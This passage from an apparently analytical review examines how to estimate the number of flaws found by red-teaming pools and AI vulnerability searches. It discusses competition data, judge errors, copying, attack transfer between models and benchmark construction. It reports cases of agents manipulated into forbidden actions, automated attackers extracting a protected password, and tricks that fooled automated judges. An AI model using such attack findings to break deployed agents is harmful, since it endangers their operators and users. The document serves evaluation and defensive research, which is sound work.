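Jain and colleagues also provide a small pool that shows the effect of the counting rule. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each attacked all three models, including itself, across 21 scenarios. Each attacker had five battles per scenario against each model, with up to 15 rounds per battle.

Jain and colleagues report that pooling the three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. They merged only exact duplicates, and the combined totals equal the sums of the three attackers' counts, so there were no duplicates to merge. Readers can also count the broken scenarios from the detailed results.

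| Model under attack | Texts, best attacker | Texts, all three | Scenarios, best attacker | Scenarios, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 | 9 | 12 |

In the count by scenario, pooling added nothing against Opus, one scenario against GPT-5.4 and three against Gemini. The number of distinct flaws is probably between the scenario count and the text count, because a scenario can have several flaws. The three attackers together also had three times as many battles as any one of them, so running a single attacker for longer would have produced some of the gain in texts.

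Even the ranking of attackers can depend on whether texts or scenarios are counted. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini was the best attacker by number of texts, with 24 to Opus's 22, but Opus was the best by number of scenarios, with nine to Gemini's eight.

### Mistaken successes

As in the thousand-flaw example, a judge's mistakes raise the Chao bound, and in a large competition a small share of mistakes can raise it a great deal. Suppose that the 8,648 successes of 2026 exploited 300 real flaws, of which 60 were found by exactly one participant and 40 by exactly two. With hundreds of participants, the Chao lower bound is 300 + 60²/(2 × 40), or 345. If the judge also wrongly counted 60 attacks as successes, each unlike anything else in the pool, they would make up only 0.7 per cent of the successes but double the number of items found once. The pool would appear to hold 360 flaws, and the bound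 would rise to 540. The estimated number of undiscovered flaws would quadruple, from 45 to 180, because the formula squares the number of items found once.

Competitions are especially prone to such mistakes because participants win money for satisfying the judge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives examples from 2025 of attacks that passed the automated judges. In one scenario, participants had to make the agent write a certain amount of text in a forbidden language, and one participant reached that amount by having it repeat a single word. In another, they had to make the agent knowingly overcharge for a medicine, and one participant persuaded it that the higher price was fair.

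The appeals process could not correct these mistaken successes, because nobody had a reason to appeal against a success. Participants appealed when the judges rejected an attack, so appeals removed only mistaken failures from the data.

In a competition that Jain and colleagues organised in March and April 2026, participants wrote programs to attack or defend a single fixed model. Under the original scoring, attackers won 4,277 of 18,422 battles. In 838 of those wins, the defender's software had failed. Excluding them left 3,439 wins, stricter checks of the output left 2,526, and a filter for ambiguous cases left 2,328. Nearly half of the original wins depended on the scoring rule. The gap between the best and worst defenders also shrank, from 45 percentage points to 21.

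One precaution is to run every successful attack again. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, which applies the Chao formula to fragments of prompts, counts a fragment only if its effect on the model is repeatable. For attacks, a single repeat would be too strict. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences three times each against the model they had broken, and 67 per cent of the replays worked. A real attack that works half the time has a 50 per cent chance of failing a single repeat, but only a 3 per cent chance of failing five in a row. Repeats won't catch a trick that fools the judge every time, so somebody also has to read a sample of the successes.

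### Contributors who are not independent

The theory behind overlap estimates assumes that contributors run separate searches of comparable size. In the 2026 competition, about 50 of the 464 participants accounted for 88 per cent of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues found five clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest cluster, which covered 21 scenarios and 9 models, and each of the next three clusters also had a single author. A pool that appears to have hundreds of contributors may therefore come mostly from a few dozen.

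Participants also chose their own targets, which can create positive or negative dependence. The organisers tried to spread attention evenly by giving the models random names for each participant, which also made the default target effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

Participants who broke one model could adapt the same attack for the others. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. The 2025 prizes encouraged this reuse, because an entrant who broke 40 combinations with one template earned as many unique breaks as someone who found 40 separate flaws.

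Chen and colleagues could measure copying between people directly because Tensor Trust showed players the text of every attack on their accounts. When an attack broke a player's defences, the player used the same text against someone else within a week in 10 per cent of cases. For comparable attacks that were circulating but had not reached the player, the rate was 0.03 per cent. In 23 per cent of the successful hijacks studied, the attacker had received the text before first using it. These results show that people copy successful attacks when they can, but they are not estimates for other competitions, because Tensor Trust players could see far more of one another's work than most competitors can.

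Copying lowers an overlap estimate of the total, while merging only exact duplicates raises it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Reusing a pool on another model

TREC researchers reuse a pool to score a new search system. The obvious way to reuse a red-teaming pool is to run its attacks against a new model. Attacks that work prove that the new model has flaws. Those that fail are harder to interpret, because people found the attacks in the pool by attacking other models.

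Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. About 53 per cent worked on Qwen3 VL, 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5. Transfer depended heavily on which model an attack had first broken. The 44 attacks that had first broken Opus worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while none that had first broken Qwen worked on Opus. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same tendency for 2025, along with high transfer between models from the same developer. Zou says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15 to 50 per cent of that competition's attacks transferred to other models.

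Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the most robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, which most models share. That is plausible, but 44 attacks is a small sample, and only a few people may have written them. Participants may also have adapted some attacks for Opus from ones they had used on weaker models, and these would naturally work on the weaker models.

The 2026 transfer rates include each model's own attacks, which puts models that took part in the competition at a disadvantage compared with those that didn't. Gemini 3 Pro had not taken part, and only 16 per cent of the attacks worked on it, against 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But 344 of the attacks were Gemini 2.5 Pro's own. Even if all 344 worked on it again, its rate on the others would be about 37 per cent, so Gemini 3 Pro did resist this pool better. The correction matters more for Opus. About 67 attacks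 worked on it, including at least half of its own 44, so its rate on other models' attacks was at most about 1.7 per cent.

Jain and colleagues made this correction when they replayed their 62 sequences against all three models. They excluded the sequences that attackers had originally found against the model being tested, much as TREC leaves out a contributor's unique finds.

| Model tested | Success rate, all sequences | Success rate, others' sequences only |
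|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.8% | 40.3% |

Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 and Gemini succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 4 of 150 trials. When automated attackers targeted Opus directly, they obtained a protected password in 30 of 60 battles in one scenario, compared with 6 of 60 against GPT-5.4 and 3 of 60 against Gemini. This weakness was largely specific to Opus, so a pool of attacks developed against the other two models would contain few that exploit it.

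Transfer between individual models was also lopsided. Sequences found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A low success rate for old attacks may therefore mean that the new model is robust, that the pooled attacks were found against weak models, or that the new model is vulnerable to different attacks.

The attacks that organisers make public can be a poor sample for another reason. Dziemian explains that Gray Swan released 95 attacks on Qwen because they had not worked on any closed model and so were safe to publish. This is a sensible security measure, but a developer of a closed model who runs the 95 attacks and finds that none work has learned very little, because the organisers chose attacks that had already failed on closed models.

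### How each pool became a benchmark

In both competitions the organisers drew a smaller set of attacks from the pool to test other models.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in the pool | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Extra filter | A stricter automated judge | None beyond removing identical texts |
| Maximum per model and scenario | 5 | 9 |
| Attacks in the benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 |
| Share of the pool | 8% | 31% |

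The caps work somewhat like TREC's pool depth, because they keep the easiest combinations from filling the set. In 2025 a full set would have held 22 × 44 × 5 = 4,840 attacks, so the benchmark is 97 per cent full and has almost the same number of attacks for each model. In 2026 many combinations had fewer than nine successes or none. That benchmark has 344 attacks found against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 found against Opus 4.5, although the attacks on Opus transferred best. A model's average score on the 2026 benchmark therefore depends mostly on how it handles attacks found against weaker models.

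Neither cap limits how many attacks one participant or one template can contribute, so evaluators who want variety would have to cluster the successful attacks and then sample from the clusters.

Even so, an old pool can be very good at proving that a new model has flaws. A single attack from the 2025 benchmark broke between 20 and 60 per cent of behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks broke nearly all of them on most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

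### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. However many patients take part, the comparison doesn't show which treatment is better. The second condition, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately estimate the quantity it is meant to measure.

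To meet the first condition, they recommend specifying in advance what counts as a success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue and how often, and what resources and information the attackers have. The name "attack success rate" can mislead, because many studies use it for the share of harmful goals that at least one attack achieved. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes publishing that share separately as "union coverage". If three variants of an attack succeed on 30, 25 and 20 of 100 requests, and together succeed on 45, the best single rate is 30 per cent and the union coverage is 45 per cent. In the 2025 competition, union coverage was 100 per cent for every model, so it couldn't distinguish between them, but the success rate per chat varied more than fourfold.

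The second condition can fail even if a judge is equally accurate on every model. Suppose two models each comply with half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On the first model, it recognises 76 per cent of real successes and wrongly accepts 16 per cent of failures, so the measured success rate is 46 per cent. On the second, it recognises 90 per cent of successes and wrongly accepts 30 per cent of failures, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues use this case to argue that researchers should report a judge's errors separately for each model. They also cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models. A rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24 per cent on Claude Haiku, while a language-model judge gave it 36 per cent on Sonnet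 and 64 per cent on Haiku.

The list of harmful requests can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's policy. They judged one to be a clear violation, seven to be borderline and two to be plainly allowed. If a model answered all ten, the attack success rate in this category would be 100 per cent, even though only one request clearly violated the policy.

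By these standards, rates from different competitions are not comparable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.6 per cent in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5 per cent in 2026 come from different scenarios, and the 2026 attackers had the extra task of concealment. Rates from a single competition may not be comparable either. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall rate of 12.7 per cent in its breakdown of the 2025 results by type of violation, but Gray Swan's totals come to 3.5 per cent, presumably because the attempts were counted or averaged differently.

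Participants' choices can also distort a comparison within one competition. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, with attack success rates of 10 per cent in tool-use scenarios and 2 per cent in coding. If participants direct 80 per cent of their attempts on the first model at tool use but 20 per cent on the second, the overall rates will be 8.4 and 3.6 per cent. Averaging the rates for each scenario with equal weights removes this difference. In 2026 the comparison was also uneven because three models couldn't process images and so missed the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had its highest rate, 16.2 per cent.

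### The case for competitions as relative measures

The organisers' best argument is that these problems are too small to explain the largest differences. In 2026, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times the rate against Opus 4.5. The number of people who attacked a model was not clearly related to its rate, and the models' ranking stayed largely the same as the competition went on. The ranking also stayed broadly the same when the organisers reran a fixed set of attacks, which removes differences in effort, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the most vulnerable. Judge errors are also an unlikely explanation, because in 39 of the 41 scenarios a program had to confirm that the agent had taken the harmful action.

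Competitions also have an advantage over fixed tests, which developers can train against and which soon go out of date. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that people who adapt their attacks to each target better show how well defences will hold up against real adversaries. As in TREC, a competition can compare systems fairly without finding every attack that works.

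This argument is much weaker for small differences. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.47 per cent with reasoning and 1.61 per cent without. If every chat is treated as independent, with more than 100,000 chats each, the gap is nearly three standard errors, which would normally count as significant. But if each participant had about 100 chats with each model and the correlation between one person's results was 0.1, the standard errors would be 3.3 times as large and the gap would be less than one of them. Under the same assumptions, the gap of five percentage points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B would still be about 16 standard errors. The organisers have the logs to replace these assumed figures with real ones. They could, for instance, remove one prolific participant at a time and check whether the order changes.

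An overall ranking can also hide large differences in where models fail. Jain and colleagues found no significant difference across all scenarios between Opus 4.6, which lost 7.9 per cent of battles, and GPT-5.4, which lost 9.5 per cent. Yet Opus was far worse at protecting the password. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest overall, protected it best, but accepted forged reviewer scores in 26 of 60 battles, while Opus accepted none. A company choosing a model to handle passwords would find the results for that one scenario more useful than the overall rate.

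## Whether red-teaming systems fail independently: experiments and field reports

Participants in a public competition can copy one another. Organisers can prevent this more easily with automated red-teaming systems by running each one separately and merging the results afterwards. But running systems separately does not make them independent. Two systems may find and miss the same flaws because they received the same instructions, run on the same language model, or use the same published attacks.

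### Where the dependence comes from

The instructions given to teams can make an overlap estimate too high or too low. Suppose a model has 300 flaws, 100 in each of three categories of harm, and two teams each find a random half of the flaws in any category they test. If both teams test all three categories, each finds 150 flaws, they share 75, and the overlap formula gives the correct total of 300. If their instructions mention only the first category, each team finds 50 flaws, they share 25, and the estimate is 100, which is correct for that category but omits the 200 flaws in the other two. If the organisers give each team a different category, the estimate is far too high, as it was for the two teams that divided their work.

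When red-teaming systems share a language model, the estimate is usually too low. Most automated systems use a language model to write and refine their attacks, and two systems built on the same model tend to produce similar attacks and can have the same gaps. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had to turn off their attacker model's reasoning mode because the model refused to write attacks with it on. If an attacker model always refuses to work on one kind of harm, every team that uses it will miss the flaws there.

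Published attacks also tend to lower the estimate. Most teams try the well-known ones early, so the flaws these attacks expose appear on many lists.

### What the instructions change

To test how much instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some defined the harms in detail, while others never explained what counted as harmful.

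The researchers took instructions from five real red-teaming exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the Korean university KAIST and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three categories of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The broadest versions named only a category, such as physical harm. The next level named a type of harm within it, and the most specific added one example. The same attacker model then wrote 100 attacks for each version, using the same method, and the researchers ran them on five target models. After they dropped faulty responses, 20,812 of 22,500 remained.

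| Category of harm | Success rate, broad instructions | Narrower | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More specific instructions lowered the success rate for two of the categories, but the most specific ones raised it for psychological harm. The success rate was 18.0 per cent for short instructions, 14.9 per cent for medium-length ones and 19.2 per cent for long ones. Instructions with examples did better than those without (21.7 per cent against 14.4), and instructions that defined the harm did worse than those that did not (15.1 against 18.7).

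The results for examples and definitions are less secure than the rest because the researchers did not add or remove these features themselves. They compared those of the five original exercises that had the features with those that did not, so any other difference between the exercises could account for part of the gap.

Feffer and colleagues estimated that the odds of success typically shift by a factor of 1.24 from one category of harm to another, and by a factor of 1.31 from one target model to another. These shifts would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 20 and 21 per cent respectively. The category of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of model, although three categories and five models are a small basis for these estimates. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a stronger model as the attacker or as the target.

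Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery". That is plausible, since testers seldom find harms that nobody asked them to look for, but the experiment measured only success rates. Two sets of instructions with the same success rate might expose the same flaws or entirely different ones. To measure dependence, researchers would have to group the attacks by flaw and check whether two attackers with the same instructions find more of the same flaws than two with different instructions. This test would be especially interesting for attackers given examples, because if imitating the examples is what makes an attacker succeed more often, two attackers with the same examples may also produce more of the same attacks.

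### Varied attacks and varied routes

A system that keeps producing the same attack adds little to a pool. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, measured this repetition with a framework that includes 37 published attack methods. For each method, they averaged the distance in meaning between all pairs of successful attack prompts, where a score of 0 means that the prompts are identical.

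Against GPT-5.2, the scores ranged from 0.820 for the most varied method to below 0.001 for three others. Those three scores may be misleading. One of the methods succeeded on only 0.5 per cent of requests. The reported rates all come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 requests and therefore a single success, with no other successful prompt to compare it with. The other two methods use images, so their text may stay the same while the pictures change. Even without these three, the spread is large, since a text-based method with a success rate of 14.5 per cent, or about 29 successes, scored only 0.055.

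The variety of a method's attacks was only loosely related to its success rate. One method succeeded on 97.5 per cent of requests with a diversity score of 0.174, while another that Wang and colleagues class as highly varied succeeded on 11 per cent. Choosing contributors to a pool by success rate alone could therefore fill it with near-identical attacks.

However, the scores compare attacks within a method, so they don't measure how much different methods overlap. Two methods may expose the same flaws or completely different ones, however varied each method's attacks are. Wang and colleagues also used one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for all the attack-writing and planning roles, so their 37 methods are not fully separate.

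Repeated runs of a single system can also look more varied than they are. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four language models each make 100 attacks on a server built with three deliberate weaknesses. Erdem divided each attack into phases and counted the different sequences of phases each model followed.

GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences in its 100 runs, qwen2.5-coder 69 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 48. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 28, but that figure is not comparable because Erdem mistakenly ran it at a more random setting and service errors cut short 39 of its runs. The other three figures partly reflect run length, because longer sequences have more chances to differ. GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 steps and qwen2.5-coder 12.

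All 98 of GPT-4o-mini's sequences led to some or all of the same three weaknesses, and 56 of the runs exploited all three. Counting each sequence as a find would make the supply of finds seem almost endless, because at least 96 of the sequences appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate from that count is that the next run has about a 96 per cent chance of following a new sequence.

### Different copies of the target

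Overlap also depends on whether the contributors attack exactly the same model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model trained a second time in the same way would be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues did three pretraining runs on each of 25 text collections, varying random choices such as the order of the documents. They then made two safety-trained versions of each of the 75 resulting models, changing only the order of the training examples. The final 150 models each had about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

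The researchers sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse. More than a third of these prompts came from HarmBench, which also supplied the harmful requests for OpenRT and the attack software for the framing study. So three research groups relied on the same source without needing to consult one another.

To compare two models, Chang and colleagues correlated their failure rates across all the prompts. Twenty replies per prompt give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, and this noise makes the models look less alike than they are. To correct for this, they divided the observed correlation r by √(ρ<sub>a</sub>ρ<sub>b</sub>), where ρ<sub>a</sub> and ρ<sub>b</sub> are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability measures how closely the failure rates from one half of its replies match those from the other half, adjusted to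 the full 20 replies. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.76 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.80.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | Relative success of the most effective tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Text, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
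| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A jailbreak counts as reliable here if it worked at least 90% of the time. The last column shows how well the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model did on the other.

Most of the drop came from changing the pretraining run, and changing the text as well made little further difference. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice on their own computers, with the same random choices. The two new models correlated at only 0.844 with the original and with each other, because tiny differences in how processors carry out calculations accumulate during training. Repeating a training recipe will therefore not produce a model with exactly the same weaknesses. The text did, however, explain about half of the variation between models in how often they failed overall.

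The models differed less than the paper's title suggests. A correlation of 0.81 is high, and the jailbreaks that worked best on one model worked almost as often on another. The models differed much more in how attacks ranked against each other. The same attack template, out of 91, was the most successful on both models in 67 per cent of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27 per cent of pairs from different runs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed about a quarter of the time on a model from a different run.

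The automated judge classified many refusals as compliance, which raised its estimate of the average failure rate to 52.8 per cent. Chang and colleagues checked a sample of its labels and corrected the rate to 27.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 23.0 to 32.4. The judge's errors could also inflate the similarity between copies, because it may make the same mistake on two nearly identical replies. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's decisions. By their labels, the correlation between copies from one pretraining run exceeded that between models from different runs by 0.156, compared with 0.203 by the judge's labels on the same responses. The difference remained positive, but its interval was wide, from 0.036 to 0.294. Even a correctly labelled failure to refuse is not always a harmful answer.

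A pool built against one version of a model will therefore be incomplete for another. The comparison works in both directions, so a full list of the prompts that reliably break one model contains about 61 per cent of those that reliably break a second model trained on the same text. This figure measures recall, because the researchers tried every prompt on both models, but only within their fixed list of prompts. After an ordinary update to the safety training, the share could be lower than the 75 per cent for two copies of one run, because an update usually changes the safety examples and those copies had seen the same examples in a different order.

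Mixing versions also distorts an overlap estimate. Suppose two versions have 1,000 flaws each, with 610 in common, and one team tests each version and finds a random half of its flaws. Each team finds 500, and they share about 153. The formula gives about 1,640 flaws, although each version has only 1,000 and the two together have 1,390. Shared attacks and attacker models usually cause the opposite error, an underestimate. We don't know whether larger models differ as much from run to run.

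### Geer's proposal and duplicate reports

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, asked whether vulnerabilities in software are dense or sparse. Fixing one is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes almost no difference if it has 6,000. To find out which is the case, Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed borrowing the overlap estimate from wildlife biology by hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same software and comparing what they found.

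Geer recognised that the most skilled searchers do not share their results and that some vulnerabilities are far easier to find than others. For the second problem, Geer cited a 1993 simulation study that recommended a separate estimate for each level of difficulty.

Geer also described a method based on removal. If each search catches the same fraction of whatever remains, and the searchers remove what they catch, the original number is

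N̂ = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the first and second catches. Catches of 78 and 57 imply about 290 to begin with. Software patches work as removals, so Geer suggested that a steady flow of patches over time would be a sign that flaws are dense.

By 2026 many people were searching the same code with AI, and maintainers began to see their findings overlap. Security teams usually keep a reported flaw secret under an embargo while they prepare a fix. In April 2026, Lang (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the cryptography team at the software company Red Hat was receiving duplicate reports from independent groups using language models before embargoes had ended. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds,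 who leads the kernel's development, attributed the duplication to "different people finding the same things with the same tools", in a post quoted by Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

These reports show that duplicates happen, but none gives the share of flaws that more than one group found. A company selling AI security services disputed that duplicates were common, saying it had sent about a dozen reports to one project and nobody had called them duplicates. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that many maintainers no longer answer bad reports. A dozen reports is also too few to settle the matter, because even if one report in ten were a duplicate, a batch of twelve would contain none 28 per cent of the time.

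Duplicates can make a program look almost free of undiscovered flaws. Suppose users of one AI model send a project 100 reports describing 20 different flaws, three of which were reported only once. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new flaw is 3 per cent. The maintainers fix all 20, and a second search of equal effort with the same model finds one more. Geer's removal formula gives an original total of 400/19, or about 21 flaws, so none seem to be left. Both calculations may be accurate for flaws that this model tends to find, but they would miss any that it never finds, even if there were another 60. Bachmeyer likewise suggests that a duplicate may be a sign of "low-hanging fruit".

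A new tool can show how much earlier ones missed. Firefox had been through decades of security review when Anthropic searched it with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to Aggarwal and Singh's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, the two-week search produced 112 bug reports, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, confirmed 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them severe.

The network tool curl is a less clear case. In May 2026 Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found just one low-severity vulnerability in curl's heavily searched code. In October curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, described a continuing high volume of reports, mostly of good quality. These reports cast doubt on the inference that few vulnerabilities were left after the earlier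 search, but they do not show how many it had missed, because many described ordinary bugs and new code may have added some flaws.

Human searchers duplicate one another's work too. Cyentia's *Probability of Zero-Day Co-Discovery at Scale* cites a set of competitions in which 171 of 228 vulnerabilities, or 75 per cent, were found by more than one team. It also cites a study by Lilian Ablon and Andy Bogart in which the median overlap over a year was 5.76 per cent. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that high overlap can come from focusing many people on one target, as a red-teaming pool does.

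### Different model families

The strongest evidence against heavy dependence comes from the security company Echo. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo searched three open-source projects with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, using the same software and validation process for each. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

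The Chao bound for these counts is about 167 undiscovered issues, for a total of 288. The counts are close to what independent searches would produce. If three equally capable models searched independently for 288 equally easy issues, and each found about a sixth of them, then on average 100 issues would be found by only one model, 20 by exactly two, and one by all three. But the bound again leaves out issues that none of the three models can find, and false alarms that survived validation would inflate it. If a third of the issues found by only one model were false, the bound on undiscovered issues would fall from 167 to about 75.

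Low overlap between models may also come from randomness within each one. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports tests by Contrast Security, another security company. Three different AI scanners agreed on 5 per cent of their findings on the same code, while three runs of a single scanner reproduced 17 per cent. If both figures mean the share of findings common to all three scans, using different scanners reduced agreement by about 70 per cent, but most of the disagreement also occurred between runs of one scanner. Random false alarms seldom recur, so they may have lowered both figures.

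Randomness reduces the overlap between runs without increasing the number of flaws a tool can find. For example, a program might have 1,000 flaws, of which a scanner can find 200, each with a 50 per cent chance per run. Two runs find 100 flaws each and share 50, so the estimated total is 200. A different scanner might also be able to find 200 flaws with the same chance per run, half of them the same ones. If it does the second run, the two runs share only 25 flaws, and the estimate rises to 400. That is more than the 300 flaws the two scanners can find between them, but far below 1,000.

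Erdem's server provides a small test in which the total number of weaknesses, three, is known. Qwen succeeded on them in 79, 44 and 42 per cent of runs. GPT-4o-mini also did best on the first (98, 69 and 83 per cent), while Gemini did slightly worse on the first than on the other two (85, 92 and 92 per cent). These rates determine the average overlap between two separate runs, and therefore the result the overlap formula would give if chance variation were ignored.

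| Pair of runs | Estimated weaknesses | True number |
|---|---|---|
| qwen and qwen | 2.74 | 3 |
| qwen and GPT-4o-mini | 2.89 | 3 |
| qwen and Gemini | 3.03 | 3 |

Pairing qwen with itself makes the estimate 9 per cent too low. Pairing it with a model that has similar preferences reduces the error to 4 per cent, and pairing it with Gemini, whose preferences differ, nearly removes the error. The improvement depends on how differently the second model searches, which a different name or maker does not guarantee. The test is also easy, because every model could find all three weaknesses.

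Evidence beyond companies' overlap figures also suggests that model families search differently. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test in which Claude Opus and Qwen 3.6 each succeeded where the other failed when they examined whole files. But in Jain and colleagues' study, the three AI attackers, each from a different developer, together broke at most three more scenarios than the best attacker did alone, although attackers that broke the same scenario may have found different flaws in it.

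Low overlap between two searches is also compatible with the maintainers' complaints. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that attackers can get the same findings by asking their own language model, which seems to conflict with Echo's results. But suppose 100 groups search for 1,000 flaws, and each group has a 5 per cent chance of finding any given flaw. Each group would find about 50 flaws, and any two groups would share only two or three. Across all 100 groups, about 96 per cent of the flaws would have at least two finders. The maintainers would see duplicates constantly, and in this case the search would be almost complete. If the groups' tools could reach only 50 of the 1,000 flaws, with the same 5 per cent chance of finding each, about 96 per cent of those 50 would still have at least two finders, but no group would find the other 950.

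The best measurement of what people add to automated systems still comes from TREC-8, where nearly a quarter of the known relevant documents came only from runs with human help, and further automatic runs recovered few of them. None of the studies of AI attackers described here made the equivalent measurement, which would require human and automated teams to attack the same version of a model and merge their findings by flaw.
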